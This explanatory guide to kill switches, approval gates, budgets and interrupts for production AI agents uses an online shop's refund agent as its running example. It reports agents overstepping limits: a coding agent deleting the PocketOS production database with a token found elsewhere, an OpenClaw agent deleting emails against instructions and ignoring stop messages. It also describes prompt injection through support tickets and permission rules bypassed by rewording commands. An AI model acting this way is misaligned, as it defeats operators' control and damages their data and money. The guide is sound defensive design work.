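# Kill switches and per-action human approval for AI agents in production

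## What kill switches, approval gates, budgets and interrupts do

An AI agent is an AI model that works in a loop: it chooses an action, ordinary software carries the action out, and the model reads the result and chooses again. An agent is in production when its actions affect real customers, accounts and money. Operators have two basic controls: a kill switch, which ends the agent's work, and an approval gate, which holds a single action until a person approves or rejects it. They can also set a budget, which is a software-enforced limit on money, steps, time, number of actions or tokens (the units of text that model providers charge for), or use an interrupt, which pauses the agent's work and saves it so that someone can resume it later.

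The example throughout is a customer-service agent for an online shop. It has three tools, which look up orders, send emails and issue refunds through a payment provider. It handles 1,000 tickets a day, and each ticket starts one run. A run is one execution of the agent on one task, from the start until it finishes or is stopped. Every run sends an email, and 200 of the 1,000 also issue a refund, which averages $40. All figures in the example are illustrative.

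### The agent loop

The model in this agent has no direct access to the order database, the mail server or the payment provider. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts it, "The model never runs anything on its own." The model returns a structured request, known as a tool call, that names a tool and its arguments. Separate software, called the harness, carries out the call and returns the result. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) uses "harness" more broadly, for the whole environment that governs what a model can reach, do and remember, but the narrower meaning is enough for understanding the controls.

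A ticket about a kettle that arrived broken might go like this:

1. The harness sends the model the customer's message, the shop's instructions and a description of the three tools.
2. The model responds with a tool call to look up the order. Nothing outside the run has changed yet.
3. The harness queries the order database and sends the result back to the model, along with the conversation so far.
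4. The model responds with a tool call for a refund of $38. The harness sends the request to the payment provider and returns the provider's answer to the model.
5. The model responds with a tool call for an email to the customer. The harness hands the email to the mail server and returns a confirmation.
6. The model responds with text and no tool call, and the harness ends the run.

In the guide to its toolkit for building agents, Anthropic counts each pass through the loop as a turn, so this run takes four turns, three with a tool call and a last one without. Unless the builder sets a limit, the loop continues until the model returns a response with no tool call. A runaway loop is a run that keeps acting and spending without getting closer to its goal.

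Some tools run outside the shop's harness. Anthropic runs web search on its own servers, for example, and has usually executed the search by the time the harness sees the response, so a control in the harness comes too late to stop it. The refund and email tools are the shop's own, so the harness receives each of those calls before it runs.

### Where a side effect passes its commit point

A side effect is a change that a tool call makes in the world outside the run. Looking up an order has no side effects, but the email and the refund each have one. Each side effect has a commit point, the moment after which the tool can no longer undo it. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that treats an agent's task somewhat like a database transaction. It places the commit point where an effect becomes durable or externally visible and the software can no longer roll it back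 automatically. A change to a working copy of a file commits when the system promotes it to the real workspace. An external effect commits on dispatch, so the shop's email commits at the handover to the mail server in step 5.

For an ordinary card refund, the commit point comes when Stripe accepts the request in step 4, because the agent's refund tool can't cancel it after that. The tool would use Stripe's programming interface, where, according to Stripe's *Cancel a refund*, only refunds with the status "requires_action" can be cancelled. Only refunds to payment methods that need the customer to do something can have that status. An employee might still cancel a card refund in Stripe's web dashboard, but Stripe's *Canceling a refund* describes a very short window for doing so. Once it has closed, the shop has to create a new charge to recover the money. A refund that Stripe processes by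 email has a later commit point, since the shop can cancel it until the customer submits bank details.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over time, gives a general reason for this difficulty: payments and messages often cannot literally be undone because the agent does not own them. Only 27 of the 435 works it covers exposed any rollback mechanism.

Builders can sometimes delay the commit point. Chen and colleagues hold outgoing actions in an outbox and release them only after checking the task as a whole. A cruder option for the shop is to keep each email in a queue for ten minutes, during which the tool can still delete it. In both cases, a control can prevent the side effect if it acts between the model's tool call and the commit point. After that, it can only report the side effect, try to compensate for it, or stop the next one.

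### The four controls

If the shop wants a supervisor to decide on every refund above $100, it needs an **approval gate**, which holds a tool call before its commit point until a person approves or rejects it. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes one for a similar support agent, whose tool cancels orders. When the model calls the tool, the software records a pending approval instead of executing the call, then returns the pending item and a saved state of the run to the application. The application approves or rejects the item and resumes the same run from that state. If the run continues after a rejection, the model receives a rejection message instead of a result. Anthropic says the model then typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed.

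The person is the easiest part of an approval gate to leave out. OpenAI allows either a person or a policy to make the decision, and its sample code logs each pending call and then immediately approves it. That is reasonable for demonstrating the interface, but a builder who copied the code unchanged would have a gate that pauses each call without anyone reviewing it.

A **kill switch** is a control outside the model that ends a run, an agent (with all its current runs) or a whole fleet of agents. If the refund agent starts paying out on forged receipts, an employee or an automatic monitoring rule can trigger the switch. This does not reverse refunds that have already committed. It also stops tasks wherever they are, so a kill between steps 4 and 5 leaves a customer with a refund but no email explaining it until someone picks the ticket up again.

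A **budget** takes effect even if nobody notices that something is wrong. The shop might allow each run 20 turns, $1 of model costs and one refund, and the harness keeps count. Zhou and colleagues report that production harnesses enforce maximum step counts, cost ceilings, timeouts and limits on how many levels deep agents can start other agents. When a run reaches a turn or spending limit in Anthropic's toolkit, it ends with a result that includes the limit reached, the cost so far and an identifier the application can use to resume the session. The toolkit checks spending after each model response, because the cost isn't known until then, so a run can exceed its cap by at least part of a response.

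Anthropic's spending cap counts the cost of using the model and doesn't include refunds, so a run that uses four cents' worth of tokens could give away $4,000. The shop therefore needs its separate limit on the number or amount of refunds, and the harness has to check that limit before it sends the refund call.

An **interrupt** pauses a run and saves its state so that someone can later resume, redirect or end it. According to LangChain, the company behind the agent framework LangGraph, an interrupted LangGraph run waits indefinitely until the application resumes it. Approval gates commonly use interrupts to wait for a decision, but an interrupt need not involve an approval. An operator could pause the kettle run because the order database is down and resume it an hour later without anyone deciding whether to approve the refund.

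| Control | What it acts on | When it acts | Who or what triggers it | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval gate | One tool call | Before that call's commit point | A rule that matches the call; a person then decides | A pending call in a paused run, which can continue after either decision |
| Kill switch | A run, an agent or a fleet | At any time, but it prevents only side effects that have not committed | A person or a monitoring rule | Ended runs, perhaps with tasks half done; earlier side effects remain |
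| Budget | Usually one run; sometimes all use over a period | When a count reaches its limit, before further model use or actions | Software that counts | A stopped run and a record of what it used; some systems can resume it |
| Interrupt | One run | At a pause point, before the next step | Code in the workflow, a gate or an operator | Saved state and any pending call |

### What people mean by "kill switch"

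Outside this fourfold division, "kill switch" is used very broadly. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, November 2026) applies the term to interventions as small as blocking one IP address or disconnecting one chip, and as large as disconnecting an entire data centre. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives but not enacted, is about the capability to stop a model from producing output, cut off its users or shut it down entirely.

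Vendors also differ in what they call a kill switch. MCP Ambassador's *Kill Switches* uses the name for disabling a single tool for all users while the other tools keep working. AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP05 Implement dynamic capability toggling* recommends much the same thing under a different name, arguing that taking a whole agent offline to fix one misbehaving feature is disproportionate. MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can stop one request, one session, one agent instance or everything belonging to a customer organisation. Okta, an identity-management company, uses the term for a set of manual steps an administrator takes to stop an agent from obtaining new access tokens, the credentials it presents to other systems. Policy violations and anomalous behaviour do not trigger it. TechTarget, a trade publication, counts automatic circuit breakers and temporary pauses as kill switches.

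A buyer or auditor who is told that an agent "has a kill switch" learns little without also knowing what the switch ends and who or what can trigger it. From here on, "kill switch" means only a control that ends a run, an agent or a fleet. Disabling one tool while the agent keeps working is a capability toggle, and stopping one request before it takes effect is a block on a call.

### Controls that are easy to confuse

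A **notification** can look almost exactly like a gate, but only a gate requires a decision before the commit point. In both cases the supervisor gets the same message about the same $150 refund, perhaps even with a button marked "reject". If the supervisor is asleep, a gate holds the refund until morning, whereas a notification doesn't stop the money from going out. Zhou and colleagues separate approval before execution from review afterwards, though they count as review some systems that show results to a person before committing them. An email that the agent has finished writing is still behind a gate if it stays in a queue until an employee has read it.

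An interrupt and a kill both stop a run, and TechTarget lists the "soft pause" among its types of kill switch. But an interrupt keeps the run's state, including any pending call, so that someone can continue it later. If a supervisor mistakes a paused run for a killed one, a colleague or an automatic restart could still release a pending refund. Mistaking a killed run for a paused one costs less money but creates more work, because someone has to reconstruct a half-finished ticket that a pause would have preserved.

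A **spending alert** resembles an enforced budget but doesn't stop usage. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* describes the two as alternative settings, "Alerts only" and "Spend cap enforcement". Both compare costs with an amount the customer sets, but only the cap pauses new use of the service when estimated costs exceed that amount. Requests already in progress still finish. Enforcement is delayed, so Google Cloud advises setting the cap slightly below the real limit. The cap always covers a calendar month and applies to one service within one project, rather than to one run. If the refund agent used Google's models through a single project, one looping run could use up the month's allowance and stop work on the other tickets. The cap lifts automatically at the start of the next month, even if nobody has fixed the loop.

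An **instruction in the prompt** can't block a call, though it is perhaps the most tempting substitute for a control that can. The shop could write, "Never refund more than $100 without asking a supervisor," and the model might follow this nearly every time. But if it does call for a $150 refund, a harness with no rule of its own will send that call to the payment provider. Anthropic makes the same distinction for Claude Code, its coding agent, where instructions shape what the model tries to do and the software enforces the permission rules. Instructions can also be lost when a long conversation approaches the limit of what the model can take in, because Anthropic's toolkit replaces older messages with a summary that may omit specific instructions from early in the conversation.

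Moving the rule into software fixes this only for the calls that the rule matches. In Claude Code, a rule against commands that begin with "git push", which uploads code to a shared repository, does not match "git -C . push", which does the same thing. Anthropic warns that such rules are not a security boundary around the program. The shop's $100 gate would have a similar gap if it checked each refund separately, since the model could request two refunds of $75.

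## Why neither a kill switch nor a gate is enough alone

Because a kill switch can't reverse committed side effects, the harm that gets through depends on how fast the agent acts and how long people, or the software monitoring it, take to respond. A rough estimate is:

harm before the stop ≈ harm per action × harmful actions per minute × minutes to detect, decide and stop

The harm is at least that of the first bad action, even when the multiplication gives a smaller number, because nothing triggers the kill switch before that action.

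Suppose someone discovers that the shop's agent accepts forged receipts, and submits a false $40 claim every minute overnight. A supervisor notices after eight hours, takes ten minutes to decide what to do and needs one minute to stop the agent. The shop loses $19,640 over those 491 minutes. Cutting the stop from one minute to one second would save only about $40, while an alert after 20 minutes would cut the loss to $1,240. But even the fastest response would not prevent the loss from a single wrongful refund of $4,000.

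An approval gate has roughly the opposite strengths. It can hold the $4,000 refund before any money moves, but a gate set at $100 doesn't stop any of the forged claims. Even if the shop gated every refund, the supervisor would see one plausible $40 claim at a time, and the sign of fraud might be a photograph repeated across dozens of claims. Reviewers also miss dangerous commands they are shown.

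### PocketOS: one call, nine seconds

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses to manage reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The deletion took nine seconds, according to founder Jer Crane's account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and sent a single request from the command line to Railway's programming interface (API). PocketOS had created the token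 to add and remove web domains, but the token also allowed deleting production volumes, and the API didn't require confirmation.

No operator could have stopped this in time, because nine seconds is hardly enough to read an alert and there was only one harmful action to stop.

A gate could have prevented the deletion, but only if it covered shell commands or sat inside Railway's API. The agent sent its request from the command line, so a gate on a "delete database" tool would not have stopped it. The command also identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, so a reviewer who saw nothing else might have taken it for the staging copy. The agent later wrote that it had made the same mistake, guessing that the deletion would affect only staging. A model's account of its own earlier behaviour is weak evidence, though this one fits what happened.

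The agent had written safety rules, and the one it quoted afterwards forbade destructive git commands (git is a tool for managing versions of code) unless the user asked for them. Deleting a volume through an API isn't a git command, so the rule didn't literally cover the case. Crane draws a broader conclusion: "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing."

His post, written the day after the deletion, describes a much worse loss than PocketOS ended up with. At that point Railway couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible, and the newest backup he could restore was three months old. Rental customers were arriving to collect cars, and the businesses had no record of who they were. He spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct bookings from Stripe payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

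Railway recovered the data that weekend. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that both Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said the restoration took 30 minutes once the two were in contact. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the data as restored "apparently in full", and Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees that the customer has everything back. He also disputes that the backups were gone, saying that the API call made them look unavailable in the dashboard and that Railway keeps separate disaster backups offsite. The lasting damage was therefore mostly disruption. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that PocketOS worked from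 the old backup for two days.

Other operators can't count on the same rescue. In Railway's support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), an employee told a customer who had lost a volume on 13 April that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. Dashboard deletions already had a 48-hour recovery window, and Railway extended it to the API after the PocketOS incident. This delays the commit point by two days, so a person who discovers an API deletion the next morning can now reverse it.

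### Summer Yue's inbox: stop messages that didn't work

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had more time to react but still couldn't stop her agent using her phone. In February 2026 she was running OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, on a Mac mini. After it had handled a small test inbox well for weeks, she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete in her real inbox and told it, "don't action until I tell you to."

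The agent began clearing the inbox anyway. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's account and describes the screenshots. At 6:00 pm Yue asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, including one with a comment about trashing everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a keep list. Yue ran to the Mac mini and killed the processes there.

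Çıtak (2026), in *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent*, puts the number of deleted emails at over 200. He also reports that the agent recognised its error and stopped by itself, but Yue told the agent afterwards that it stopped only when she killed all the processes on the machine, in an exchange quoted in The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. The agent's reply mentions "hundreds" of emails, some archived and others moved to the trash, so many may have been recoverable.

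Within about a minute, Yue noticed the problem and decided to stop the agent. Most of the delay came from carrying out the stop. Her messages went into a chat with the agent, where they could work only if the software recognised them as a command or the model obeyed them. Killing the processes didn't depend on the model.

Yue may have had a working switch on her phone without knowing it. PC Gamer's *I had to run to my Mac mini like I was defusing* (2026) quotes a reply to her post claiming that the word "stop" makes OpenClaw abort whatever it is doing. Yue sent several messages containing the word, but never the word alone. If the reply is right, the switch failed because it accepted only one exact message, which Yue didn't know.

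### How the instruction was lost

Yue says that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, the summarising of older messages, and that her instruction was lost in the process. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* adds that she had given the instruction only in the chat, whereas rules in the agent's memory file survive compaction. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok on Her* (2026), summarising a TechCrunch report, suggests that the agent may have gone back to what it had been doing in the test inbox.

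The agent's own reply doesn't show that it still had the instruction to wait while it was deleting emails. When Yue asked whether it remembered the instruction, it answered, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." But she had just repeated the instruction in her question.

An experiment based on the incident provides better evidence. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b a mailbox of 460 emails and nearly the same instruction as in the incident. The software compacted the conversation once it passed 100,000 tokens, and a scripted user told the agent to continue but never authorised a deletion.

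| Condition | Sessions with an unapproved deletion |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the instruction repeated | 13 of 100 |

After compaction alone, the agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had dropped the instruction, and in 2 of the 25 where the summary kept it. These figures are less precise than they look, because the 100 sessions continued from only 20 summaries, each used with five different prompts. Still, they make Yue's explanation quite plausible.

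*The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found an even larger effect in simulated workplaces, one of them a mailbox. When compaction left out the limits on what an agent was allowed to do, agents broke those limits in 87% of runs, compared with none when the summary kept them.

That zero would be a poor reason to rely on a reminder in the prompt, because Wang and colleagues' agent deleted emails in 13 sessions despite having one. In one of those sessions, the agent wrote a statement resembling approval itself and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation while calling the delete tool, and eventually deleted eight emails. The tool had no approval gate. One in the harness would have held these calls whether or not the summary kept the instruction.

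Compaction can explain why the agent started deleting emails, but not why it continued after Yue sent new messages telling it to stop. Those messages might have been waiting in a queue, or the model might have read them and carried on. Either way, she needed a way to stop the agent that didn't go through the conversation.

### Which failures each control catches

A gate on deletions would probably have saved Yue's emails, but it is less useful when the harm comes from the number of actions. The Daily Star also recounts a Bloomberg report that OpenClaw sent more than 500 unsolicited messages after Chris Boyd, a software engineer, gave it access to his iMessage account. A gate that checked each message by its wording could have let them all through. Software without AI can cause the same problem. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent a flood of orders that lost the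 firm over $400 million in about 45 minutes.

The table compares the two controls, with budgets added because they catch some of what both miss.

| Failure | Kill switch | Approval gate | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| One irreversible action, such as deleting a database | Too late for the first action; can prevent another | Can prevent it, if the call passes through the gate and the reviewer understands it | Helps only if it limits the size of a single action |
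| Many small harmful actions, such as forged $40 claims | Limits the total once someone or something detects the pattern | Tends to miss them, since each call looks acceptable | Caps their number or total value |
| A costly loop | Ends it after detection | Misses it if the repeated calls don't need approval | Ends it at the limit, even if nobody has noticed |
| An action wrongly classed as safe | Can prevent repeats, but not the first | Doesn't hold the call | Limits repeats if it counts that type of action |
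| A compromised agent | Ends its runs, but an attacker may still hold copied credentials | Holds the calls it covers, though an attacker can use other calls or mislead the reviewer | Limits the loss, though an attacker can stay under the cap |

A costly loop, such as an accounting agent's $50,000 one, is the clearest case for a budget. A budget suits this problem better than approval does because the loop can consist entirely of lookups and model calls that nobody would think to gate, and it can run for days before anyone looks at the bill.

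An action wrongly classed as safe is harder to deal with, because the gate is working as intended. The shop might gate refunds but not emails, because an email costs nothing, and the agent might then send one customer another customer's address. The kill switch can prevent a second such email, but the first has already passed its commit point. A ten-minute delay on outgoing email would give someone a chance to catch the mistake, or the shop could gate only emails that contain an address other than the recipient's.

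An attacker who compromises an agent will look for gaps in these controls. A customer could hide instructions in a ticket telling the agent to issue refunds just below the approval threshold. If the agent can read its own access tokens, the attacker might also get it to send them out. Ending the run wouldn't revoke a stolen token, so the shop would have to do that separately.

### Do narrow permissions make gates unnecessary?

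Some builders would rather remove dangerous permissions than ask people to approve dangerous actions. If an agent can't delete a database, nobody has to review a request to delete one. Abdelwahab makes a strong version of this argument about Railway's connection for AI agents. Because it uses short-lived tokens, access limited to selected projects and a fixed set of tools, he writes, "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue."

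Ying and colleagues ran 1,200 simulations, varying whether the agent was under pressure, whether it could still see the limits on its authority, and whether an unauthorised action was technically possible. When agents could no longer see the limits and an unauthorised action was possible, they broke the limits in up to 55% of runs. There were no violations when no such action was possible, though this is partly true by definition because the study counts a violation only if an unauthorised action has an external effect. The results still show why removing a permission is more dependable than reminding a model not to use it.

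Narrower permissions would have prevented both incidents. Yue had asked only for suggestions, so read-only access to her inbox would have been enough at that stage. PocketOS needed a token that could only manage domains.

PocketOS thought its Railway token had narrow permissions. Crane says that Railway's tokens couldn't be narrowed at all and that its setup screen gave no warning. Abdelwahab says that tokens could be limited to a single workspace or project, but concedes that the setup process didn't make this choice obvious and that the easiest route produced a token with too much access. On either account, a customer could easily believe a token was narrow when it wasn't. A builder can check this by using the agent's own token to try a forbidden action in a test account.

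The bigger difficulty is that some dangerous actions are part of the job. The shop can restrict its refund tool to the original payment card, the amount of the order and one refund per order. Those limits block a $4,000 refund for a $38 kettle, but not a $900 refund for a television that arrived in perfect condition, because the agent needs the same permission to refund one that arrived broken. A person or another check has to tell the two cases apart. Yue would have faced this problem as soon as she approved the first batch of deletions, because the agent would then have needed permission to delete, but only for the emails on the list.

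Narrow permissions should come first, and they will often remove the need for a gate. Gates are for high-stakes actions that the agent must be able to take but shouldn't take on its own judgement.

### Are kill switches too slow?

The opposite complaint is that a kill switch always stops an agent too late. *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents* (Smith, 2026) summarises this view as "The kill switch is dead. Containment isn't." The claim about kill switches is fair for PocketOS.

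Even when harm builds slowly, people may need longer to decide than a builder expects. Feldgoise and colleagues list what someone has to work out before ordering a stop: where the incident is coming from, which intervention would end it with the least disruption, who controls that intervention and how to reach them, and how to check that it worked. They also note that broader stops tend to cause more collateral damage. If the shop's only switch shuts down the whole agent, up to 1,000 customers a day go without a reply, so a supervisor who isn't sure anything is wrong will hesitate.

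The shop can avoid much of that delay by deciding in advance who may stop the agent without asking anyone, and by letting software stop it when a pattern is clear enough. The shop normally issues 200 refunds a day, or about one every seven minutes, and the forged claims raise that to about eight every seven minutes. A rule that stops the agent at the ninth refund within ten minutes would act after roughly eight minutes and limit the loss to about $320 instead of $19,640.

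A careful attacker could send one claim every three minutes and stay below that threshold. The loss would then grow a third as fast, at $800 an hour, and a daily limit on refunds would eventually catch it. Lowering the threshold would catch the fraud sooner, but would also stop the agent on busy afternoons when nothing is wrong.

A slow kill switch is still worth having, even though it can't be relied on to stop a single irreversible action. At one forged claim a minute, the shop loses $57,600 for each full day that nobody stops the agent.

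### When one control is enough

An agent that can only read usually doesn't need a gate. If the shop removed the email and refund tools and let employees use the agent to look up orders, no call would have a side effect that needed approval. A kill switch would be enough to deal with a malfunction, although a budget would be an easy way to limit model costs. The agent could still give an employee a wrong answer, but a gate on its lookups wouldn't prevent that.

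An agent should be called "read-only" only if its credentials, and not just its listed tools, limit it to reading. PocketOS's agent wasn't assigned to delete anything, but it was able to because it could search files and run commands. An agent with access to private data can also do harm if it can send anything out. Even a web search can disclose a customer's address if the model includes it in the query.

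A gate can be enough for an agent that makes a few large decisions a day. Suppose the agent prepares five supplier payments each morning and can't do anything else with a side effect. One employee can read all five properly, compare them with the invoices and notice if three go to the same new bank account. The agent can't pay anyone without approval, so the employee can stop all payments by withholding it. A kill switch would add little beyond saving some model costs.

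This works only while the agent prepares few payments. If it prepares 200 a day, the employee has less time for each one, several people may have to share the work, and there may be no one who sees all the payments to the new account together. The shop would then need a limit on total payments and a way to stop the agent, as well as the gate.

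## Choosing which actions wait for a human

On an ordinary day the refund agent makes about 2,200 tool calls: 1,000 order lookups, 1,000 emails and 200 refunds. At 20 seconds per call, a person would need just over 12 hours to review them all, and would spend nearly half of that time on lookups, which change nothing. The shop therefore has to let most calls run unreviewed and decide which ones need review.

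### Deny, allow, then ask

Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe a simple procedure for sorting calls. For each tool call, the harness:

1. checks the deny rules, and blocks the call if any of them matches;
2. checks the allow rules, and runs the call if one of them matches;
3. sends whatever is left to a person.

The order in which the harness checks its rules matters when a call matches two of them. Suppose the shop forbids refunds to any card except the one the customer paid with, and allows refunds of up to $100. A $30 refund to a different card matches both rules, and if the harness checked the allow rules first, it would issue the refund.

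Sending the remaining actions to a person covers cases nobody thought of. If the shop adds a tool for issuing gift cards and forgets to write a rule for it, every gift card waits for approval, which is annoying but safe. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) uses the same default in its software for classifying agents' actions, which treats a call it doesn't recognise as irreversible.

Deny rules are for things the agent never has a good reason to do. Removing the permission is better where possible, but a deny rule has one advantage over an approval gate, because a tired reviewer can't approve the call by mistake. Claude Code has a deny category for sending code or secrets to outside destinations. A user who wants to do that has to run the command personally or switch to a different permission mode.

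Allow rules cause more trouble over time, because people add them to get rid of prompts. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active command-line users had written their own rule allowing some shell commands by June 2026. Many of these rules allowed any program written in a language such as Python, which is practically the same as allowing everything, since a Python program can delete a database. Builders should expect people to add similar rules to any allow list, and should review it regularly for rules that are too broad.

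### What makes an action worth a person's time

Huang and Zhou sort actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage they would do. Waghmare and Sufi define five classes of reversibility and suggest a policy for each. The examples below are for an online shop, and some assume tools that the refund agent doesn't have.

| Class | What undoing it would take | Suggested policy | Example |
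|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing has changed | Run it | Looking up an order |
| Restorable | Putting back a recorded earlier state that nobody outside has seen replaced | Run it, then notify someone | Changing the internal label on a ticket |
| Compensable | A known further step, at a limited cost | Ask, or draw on a pre-approved budget | Booking a courier who charges $5 to cancel |
| Hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask every time | Closing a customer's account |
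| Irreversible | Nothing can recall it or make up for it | Never run it autonomously | Emailing one customer's address to another |

An action is "restorable" only if someone recorded the earlier state in full, the agent already has the authority to write it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Even then, restoring can do damage. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a saved copy of a file after someone else had edited it, they erased that person's work in all eight tests. An "undo" command is therefore a weak reason to let an action run unreviewed, unless the builder has tested the command with later changes in place.

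Taken literally, the table would also stop the refund agent from doing its job, because Waghmare and Sufi class any deliberate disclosure to an outsider as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the message afterwards. A person would have to approve all 1,000 of the shop's daily emails. But an email apologising for a late kettle does no harm, even if it counts as irreversible, and Waghmare and Sufi say that reversibility doesn't replace a judgement of severity.

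Severity is easier to judge by looking separately at the size of the action, the number of people it affects, and whether its effect leaves the organisation. Size is the most obvious factor. An $8 refund and an $800 refund are equally hard to recover, but only the larger one is worth two minutes of a supervisor's time. The number of people matters because a wrong delivery date that is a nuisance in one email is much more serious in a message to 40,000 customers. Whether the effect leaves the organisation often determines how long there is to fix a mistake. An employee can remove a customer's address from the wrong internal ticket before anyone misuses it, but not from an email already sent to a stranger.

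The environment also matters, since the same command can be routine in a test system and disastrous in production. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Narasimha, 2026) proposes the following tiers for agents that manage Kubernetes, software that runs applications across many machines.

| Action | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
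| Propose a change for review | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic; a person reviews it before it takes effect |
| Make a change | Automatic | Notify | Approval |
| Delete | Approval | Approval | Denied |

The "propose" row helps reduce prompts. The agent can prepare any number of changes, and a person reviews the finished proposal instead of each step towards it.

Tiers like these work only if the harness itself looks up which environment an action targets. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database had misidentified it as the staging copy, so a rule that relied on the agent's description would have classified the deletion as a staging action.

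Careful people will still disagree about where some actions belong. Sufi rated 148 tools with an AI assistant's help and matched the project's draft classification for 75, choosing a stricter class for 67 and a looser one for six. Some of the disagreement came from different assumptions about who might see a change. The shop could have two employees classify its actions separately and require approval for any they classify differently until they work out why.

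### Why rules must read the arguments

Sorting actions by tool name alone fails when the same tool can be harmless or harmful depending on its arguments. Narasimha's example is a command that sets how many copies of an application are running. Raising the number from three to four is routine, but setting it to zero takes the application offline.

Narasimha's sample policy checks the arguments of each call. It allows lookups within the agent's own area, requires approval for disruptive changes in production, and forbids setting the number of replicas to zero. A second check at the Kubernetes API also enforces the last rule, in case the agent uses a stolen token to bypass the first check.

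An allow rule should describe the safe case narrowly instead of listing the dangerous ones. Waghmare and Sufi give the example of a database query that starts with "SELECT", the usual word for reading data. A rule that allowed every such query could let through a change to the data, because a query can call a function that writes to the database. For the shop, "allow refunds of up to $100 to the original card for a delivered order" is much safer than "allow refunds unless the ticket looks suspicious". If an argument is missing or has an unexpected form, the call should wait for a human.

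Some of the facts a rule needs aren't in the call's arguments. A refund call might contain an order number and an amount, but not the price of the order or the refunds the customer has already received. The harness should get these from the order database, not from the model, which may be wrong or may be following instructions hidden in a ticket. Similarly, before an agent uploads code, Claude Code checks whether the destination is public or private, because an upload that is routine when the destination is private can be a leak when it is public.

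An action's risk can also depend on what the agent has already done. Sending an email is riskier after the agent has read private data, which it could then pass on. Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule that takes earlier actions into account by replaying 2,158 recorded agent runs and counting how often it would have required approval. They could link an attack to a specific action in 29 runs.

| Rule | Attack actions held, out of 29 | Approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs |
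|---|---|---|
| Hold only high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Hold anything that writes | 18 | 1,895 |
| Also consider what the agent has read | 29 | 1,904 |

Checking the history caught 11 more attack actions and added only nine prompts. All 11 depend on treating a visit to a web page as a possible data leak, and when Waghmare and Sufi treated such visits as ordinary reading, the number caught fell back to 18. The replay also doesn't show whether a reviewer would have rejected these actions, only that the rule would have held them. Still, it suggests that gating only actions that look severe is a risky way to cut prompts, because doing so removed over 40% of them but let 20 of the 29 attack actions through.

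### Why small actions need a running total

A $100 gate misses split refunds and the forged $40 claims, so the harness also needs a running total to catch them. Any refund that would take the total above a limit waits for a human, however small the refund is.

A shop could hold for human approval any refund that takes a customer's total above $100 in 30 days. The total has to carry over from one run of the agent to the next, or a customer who opens three tickets would get a new limit each time.

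A fraudster with many accounts would stay below that limit, so the shop also needs a limit on total refunds across all customers. Its refunds normally come to $8,000 a day, or about $333 an hour if they arrive evenly. Suppose it allows $1,000 an hour in unreviewed refunds. One forged claim a minute adds $2,400 an hour, so the total would reach $1,000 after about 22 minutes, and the fraudster would have received about $880 by then.

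Once the running total of refunds reaches its limit, each further refund waits for a person while the agent goes on answering other tickets. This is less disruptive than ending the run. The queue also puts suspicious claims side by side, so a supervisor is much more likely to notice the same photograph in several of them. The limit should stay in force until someone has looked at the queue, because an automatic reset would let a fraudster collect a similar amount every hour.

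### Rules for the refund agent

Putting these rules together gives the shop a short policy.

| Call | Deny | Allow | Ask a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | The order belongs to a different customer from the one on the ticket | All other lookups | Nothing |
| Send an email | More than one recipient | The recipient's address matches the order, and the text contains no other customer's details | All other emails |
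| Issue a refund | A different card, more than the order cost, or a second refund on the same order | The customer's 30-day total stays within $100 and the shop's unreviewed total stays within $1,000 an hour | All other refunds |

Suppose these rules hold 24 refunds and six emails on a typical day. At 20 seconds each, the 30 reviews would take ten minutes. The shop would do better to spend two minutes on each, which takes only an hour and gives the supervisor time to open the photograph and compare it with the order. Most of the value of sorting comes from this extra time, since a reviewer with 20 seconds can do little except check that the request looks normal.

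The email rule is the weakest part of the policy. Software can recognise an address or a card number fairly well, but it can't reliably tell whether the agent has promised a customer something the shop doesn't offer. The shop accepts that risk to avoid reading 1,000 emails a day. It could check a random sample afterwards to find out how often the agent makes such promises.

### How many actions need review

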